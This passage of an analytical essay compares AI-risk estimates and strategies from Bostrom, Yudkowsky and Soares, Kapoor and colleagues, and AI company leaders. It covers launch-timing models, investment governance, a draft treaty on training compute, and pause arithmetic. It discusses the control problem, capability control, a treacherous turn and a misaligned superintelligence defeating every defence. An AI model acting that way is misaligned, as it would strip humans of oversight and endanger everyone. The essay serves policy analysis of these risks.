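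In the online discussion, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit similarly objected that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's own wishes, which may include her children being happy or the world continuing. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that working out her odds is still useful. He added that concern for children favours waiting, while concern for ageing parents favours hurrying. He treats who should decide as a separate question, and expects that the actual process won't be especially fair.

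The best launch date is different for different people. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and people care only about how long they live. Someone with five years left should want to launch immediately, because that is her best choice whenever the risk is below about 65%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that the model assumes superintelligence would provide, so she should wait for as long as she stays that healthy and the system keeps getting safer.

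Bostrom argues that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off should favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose, and many have less time to wait. He considers the opposing view that a person who has reached about seventy has had a full life and gains little from more years. He replies that old age seems less worth prolonging mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

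If people of all ages voted purely in their own interest, most would probably choose a later launch than Bostrom's averages suggest. Old people lose the most from a delay, so they pull the average towards an early launch, but half the world's population is younger than about 30.

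## Which strategies do the authors recommend, and do they follow from the estimates?

Bostrom's timing model is for someone who can choose when to launch superintelligence, but nobody has that power. Most other advice is for those with less power, such as researchers, AI companies and individual governments.

### Bostrom's advice in 2014

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's main advice was to solve the control problem before anyone builds a superintelligence. He divided the possible solutions into capability control and motivation selection. Capability control limits what a system can do, for instance by isolating it or shutting it down at the first sign of danger. Motivation selection shapes the system's goals. He considered capability control a temporary help at best, since hardly anyone would build a superintelligence just to keep it confined forever.

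Research on control takes time, so he also cared about the order in which technologies arrive. His principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up those that protect against them. Someone who follows it would rather fund work on control than faster computer chips, because faster chips could bring superintelligence sooner without making it safer.

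Bostrom's common good principle is that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. A company could commit to this early by promising to share any profits above some enormous level with everyone. The promise would cost the company little, because it will probably never earn that much.

He also recommended strategic analysis and building up a group of able, well-motivated people who could act on the results. By strategic analysis he mainly meant looking for considerations that could reverse a plan, such as the possibility that a supposedly protective technology makes things worse. He chose these two priorities partly because they should help in many futures, so they don't require a precise estimate of the risk.

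The recommended strategies depend on whose interests count. According to *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence*, Bostrom called reducing existential risk "our principal moral priority", but added that this holds "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective". Elsewhere in the book he wrote that a person-affecting view gives people more reason to hurry, because almost everyone alive today will otherwise be dead within a century. His 2026 paper develops this argument in detail.

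The book also describes a politically unified world that would first improve its schools and collective decision-making, and would postpone machine intelligence until it had reviewed its options thoroughly. Bostrom thought such a world could wait because natural threats to humanity's existence are small over the period involved. But he didn't expect today's divided world to wait.

One objection to the 2014 advice is that researchers may be unable to solve the control problem for a system nobody has built. Bostrom himself now expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI arrives, when researchers can study the system directly. He could reply that researchers will have only months to study it if a competitor is close behind, and that they will use those months better if they already have methods to try.

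### Open global investment

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) favoured openness about safety, but worried that sharing source code could tighten the race between developers and leave no time for precautions. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) listed considerations that deserve extra weight in long-term AI policy, but did not design an institution to apply them.

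*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model in which one or more ordinary companies develop AGI under government regulation, and people and governments all over the world can buy shares in them. In its most detailed example, a single American company called AGI Corp has several classes of shares with different voting rights. Rival powers may invest too, perhaps up to 20% each. The US government can block unsafe products or halt development until the company meets safety standards, but it promises not to nationalise the company or impose confiscatory taxes.

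Some of the protections against nationalisation are technical. AGI Corp could place data centres in several countries and give each country a cryptographic key. The data centres would run only while enough countries kept sending signed messages, so no single country could stop them, but two thirds of the countries together could.

Bostrom gives three reasons for the model. It relies on property law, which is older and better tested than any institution invented for AGI. It gives powerful people in many countries a stake in the project's success, which may make them less inclined to race against or sabotage it. Governments could also adopt the model quickly because it is "basically the status quo". He says he isn't very strongly convinced by it and wants people to be able to compare it with other options.

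One objection is that poor people could buy few shares and would have little influence. Bostrom replies that a nationalised American project would exclude the 95.8% of the world's population who live elsewhere. He compares the inequality of the two arrangements using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90–0.92 for share ownership worldwide and 0.96 for a project in which all Americans have equal stakes and nobody else has any.

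This comparison works better for money than for control. In Bostrom's example, founders could hold shares with 1,000 votes each. If they held 1% of all shares and every other share carried one vote, they would have about 91% of the votes. He calls these voting numbers illustrative and would like votes to be widely spread too, but the basic model doesn't guarantee this.

A more serious objection is that shareholders want profits, and several competing companies would find it hard to stop and fix a dangerous system. Bostrom's answer depends on how dangerous AGI is. If it resembles earlier general-purpose technologies, he thinks competition is good. If a misaligned superintelligence is a real possibility, he thinks one company with a large enough lead to pause may be better, and governments could help it by restricting its rivals. He doesn't choose between these cases, but a government would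 have to, and it could hardly do so without some estimate of the risk.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* recommends a joint international project with a monopoly on AGI, designed so that the leading country can't become a dictatorship. Its model is Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that built a worldwide satellite network. Bostrom doubts that the United States and China would currently give up their own projects for a shared one, and thinks negotiating one could take years. He also points out that it would be very hard to keep secrets in a project with staff from nearly 200 countries.

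Bostrom's advice has become more modest since 2014. In his book that year, he thought superintelligence might be many decades away and asked that it benefit everyone. His 2025 paper is meant for a world in which particular companies may be close to AGI, and it proposes spreading the benefits through shareholdings, taxes and charity. He intends the proposal only for the period before full superintelligence. Neither work gives a probability of catastrophe, so they contain no evidence that a lower estimate caused the change.

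### A worldwide ban

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on their book's website, shows what an agreement might contain. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member council, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The treaty limits AI training by the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs:

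| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Other training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Member countries report it to the agency in advance, including training by companies under their jurisdiction, and the agency can monitor or pause it |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
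| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in 2025) | Allowed only in declared facilities that inspectors can visit |

The agency could permit exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving vehicles. The treaty also restricts AI research. Countries that don't join may not own the chips that could lead to superintelligence, and members would help prevent its development there. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar agreement, led by the United States and China, that would let people keep using current AI systems that are safe.

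The treaty's drafters call their numbers guesses, but the limits on chips and training are largely consistent with each other. An undeclared cluster of sixteen H100 chips can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so even at full speed it would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. It could exceed the limit on further training in about 73 days, so someone who already had a powerful model might improve it in secret. If better methods made small training runs more dangerous, the head of the agency could lower the limits immediately for 30 days while the council decided whether to keep the change.

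The treaty has no end date, but Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay, and suggest creating genetically engineered geniuses to help the world through it.

The strongest objection to a ban is that it might fail, or succeed but do great harm. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly and place nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin saw that the other countries could outvote the Soviet Union and refused, and an arms race followed. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom adds that the apparatus needed to enforce an AI ban could push the world towards totalitarianism. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the ban, so that AI advanced explosively once the ban ended.

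Supporters of a ban can reply that a country that cheats endangers itself. The MIRI researcher Abecassis and his co-authors compare the agreement to defensive alliances that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. But the danger would deter governments from cheating only if they shared something like MIRI's estimate. A government that was sure superintelligence would kill its own citizens would have no reason to build one secretly, but it might do so if it put the risk at 10% and otherwise expected to gain a decisive military advantage.

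Bostrom prefers a more limited pause. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when dangerous systems were about to appear, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. Such a pause would be easier to agree on and less likely to become permanent. Yudkowsky and Soares would consider it far too short, because they don't expect a few months of research to make current methods safe.

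### Resilience and institutional reform

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology, which will limit how quickly it affects society. They recommend a broad range of defences, of which alignment is only one. They think the most neglected is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

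For example, terrorists might use AI to design a virus. A developer can try to make its own model refuse to help, but the terrorists may find another model that doesn't refuse. Hospitals that detect outbreaks early and laboratories that make vaccines quickly would help protect people no matter which model the terrorists used. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protection that doesn't depend on controlling every model.

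The other half of Kapoor and colleagues' programme is institutional reform. They agree with the common view that AI won't cure diseases quickly because clinical trials take years, but they want to ask how regulators could make drug testing faster, perhaps by doing some of it on computers. They criticize both those who believe superintelligence will remove such obstacles and those who want to protect existing institutions from any change.

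The programme builds on *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected the view of it as a separate, possibly superintelligent species. They also opposed keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because a society that relies on a few guarded systems is vulnerable if one of them fails.

Resilience may not be enough against a superintelligence. A society can recover from a cyberattack, but not from an opponent that can defeat all its defences at once. The society might also run out of time, since institutions take years to reform and the AI Futures Project expects AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and calls for urgent work on alignment and governance.

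Kapoor and colleagues reply that AI performs much better on tasks with easily checked answers than on open-ended ones, and that forecasts of explosive progress rely too heavily on the first kind. In their first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. They plan to repeat the tests with better models, and the results could give early warning if their view is wrong. But a warning a few months before AI can improve itself would leave little time for reform.

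### Developers who state a substantial risk and keep building

Dario Amodei gave his 25% at a conference in September 2025, when an interviewer asked for his P(doom), a term he said he hates. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) also quotes him as seeing a "75% chance that things go really, really well". He was running one of the leading AI companies and has given several reasons for doing so.

One argument for building powerful AI is that somebody will build it anyway. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei calls its arrival "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". If it is inevitable, it matters who builds it and how carefully. Explaining at the Council on Foreign Relations why he and his colleagues founded Anthropic, Amodei said that AI models are unpredictable and hard to control, and that "we really needed to get it right".

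He also wants the benefits soon. According to Fortune (2025), he told an interviewer that year that his father's death made him feel the urgency of developing beneficial AI. Bostrom makes the same point with his comparison to heart surgery.

Other company leaders have given different reasons. In July 2025 Elon Musk, whose estimates go up to 20%, said that even if AI turned out badly, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." This may explain why Musk accepts the risk, but it gives no one else a reason to. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the underlying risk "actually pretty high", but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports his argument that humanity becomes more likely to rally and prevent catastrophe as the risk rises. That would require people to notice the danger in time, and a treacherous turn might give them no warning.

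The best objection to Amodei's position is that every developer can make the same argument. If five companies each keep going because the other four would, their belief that AI is inevitable helps make it inevitable. A careful company may also speed up the race by giving its rivals another competitor to beat. Amodei could reply that a company that left the race wouldn't end it, and would lose its influence over safety standards and regulation.

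Amodei's 25% estimate assumes that Anthropic stays in the race, so it can't settle this dispute alone. To decide whether Anthropic should continue, he also needs to estimate the risk if it stopped. Continuing is safer if that risk would be 27%, but if it would be 22%, Anthropic is making the world more dangerous, however careful it is.

Amodei's advice has changed much more than his estimate. He told Fortune (2023) that there was "a risk, maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". In June 2026 he gave a similar figure, 10–25%, for the collapse of civilisation, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代* (2026), a Chinese summary of an interview. In 2025 he was angry at critics who called him a "doomer" who wanted to slow things down. But CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that by September 2026 he was saying "We need to slow down", citing the exponential pace of AI development.

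His company moved in the same direction, though not steadily. Live in the Future's *Anthropic Proposed a Global AI Pause 101 Days After Removing Its Own* points out that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its binding commitment to halt development if safety fell behind. Quartz (2026) reported that in June two Anthropic leaders called for a mechanism that would let developers and governments slow or pause AI together. Critics can fairly call this convenient, but it is also what one would expect from a company that thinks a pause works only if its rivals join.

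Amodei also wants governments to require safety tests and have the legal power to block dangerous systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In July he and more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Fortune (2026) describes these as meant for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary, so people could sign whether or not they thought it already was.

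### Similar numbers, different advice

The table sets out what each author assumes.

| Author | Risk | Whose interests count | How safety improves | Can people enforce a pause? | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | No number; catastrophe is a "plausible" default | Mainly everyone who may ever live | Through research before superintelligence exists | Probably not in a divided world | Solve the control problem first |
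| Bostrom, 2026 | No number; he tries 1% to 99% | People alive now | Fastest just after AGI arrives | A short one, perhaps; long ones may backfire | Reach AGI quickly, then be ready to pause |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Nearly certain extinction with present methods | Everyone, since all would die | Much too slowly | Yes, if the major powers see the danger | Ban the development of superintelligence |
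| Kapoor and colleagues | No number | Society in general | Largely through defences outside the AI | Slowing down can buy time, but capable models will remain widely available | Build resilience and reform institutions |
| Amodei | 10–25% | Not stated; he mentions patients and the whole species | Through work on the most advanced models | Not by one company alone | Keep building, with mandatory tests and a coordinated slowdown |

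Geoffrey Hinton's usual estimate of 10–20% is close to those of two AI company heads, Amodei and Musk. In October 2025 Hinton signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. On this policy he is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares, whose estimate is several times higher, than to Amodei and Musk.

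| Speaker | Figure | Advice or action | Assumption that seems to explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 10–20% | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | Governments can stop everyone |
| Amodei | 10–25% | Build it carefully and seek a coordinated slowdown | One company that stops alone changes little |
| Musk | 10–20% | Build it | It will probably go well, and he wants to see it |

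The figures are for somewhat different outcomes, which may explain some of the disagreement. But even people who agree exactly on the risk can reach very different conclusions about what to do. Suppose there is a 25% chance that superintelligence would kill everyone if someone launched it today. The next table shows how long it would be best to wait before launching it, depending on whose interests count and how quickly research lowers the risk.

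| Yearly fall in risk | Counting only people alive now | Counting all future generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | About 101 years |
| 10% | 2.8 years | About 31 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | About 7 years |

The middle column uses Bostrom's simplest timing model. In the right-hand column, almost the only downside of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first, which I assume is 0.1% a year. The best time to launch is when the risk falls to h/(h + r), where h is that yearly chance and r is the rate at which research lowers the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105, so the threshold is 0.001/0.106, or 0.9%.

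In the top row, one person would launch immediately and the other would wait a century, even though they agree about the danger and the pace of research. This is the main difference between Bostrom's 2026 results and the impersonal argument in his 2014 book.

Whether people can enforce a pause matters just as much. Suppose a pause would halve the 25% risk if it held, but if it collapsed, a less careful developer would launch at a risk of 40%. The pause then lowers the overall risk only if its chance of collapsing is below about 45%. Two people who accept these figures should therefore reach different conclusions about the pause if one puts its chance of collapsing at 30% and the other at 60%.

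The size of the risk matters more when it is very high. If superintelligence were 95% likely to kill everyone, a failed ban could add at most five percentage points. A ban that would lower the risk to 50% if it held, and make extinction certain if it collapsed, would still lower the overall risk as long as the chance of collapse was below 90%. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore support a ban that most people expect to fail, though doing so would be unreasonable for someone who put the initial risk at 10%.

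Whether a 95% risk justifies a ban depends partly on whose interests count. Bostrom's simplest model favours launching at any risk below about 97%. To reject launching at 95%, Yudkowsky and Soares have to give some weight to future generations, or to people's reluctance to risk their lives for a 5% chance of living much longer.

Kapoor and colleagues don't give a probability, and much of what they recommend is useful without one. Better defences against pandemics and cyberattacks are worth having even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence. But Kapoor and colleagues also want resilience to be central, and they criticize people who rely mainly on slowing AI down. To put resilience first, they have to assume that society will usually survive early failures and have time to learn from them. Anyone who thought an AI was fairly likely to defeat every defence on its first attempt would have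 to give prevention more weight.
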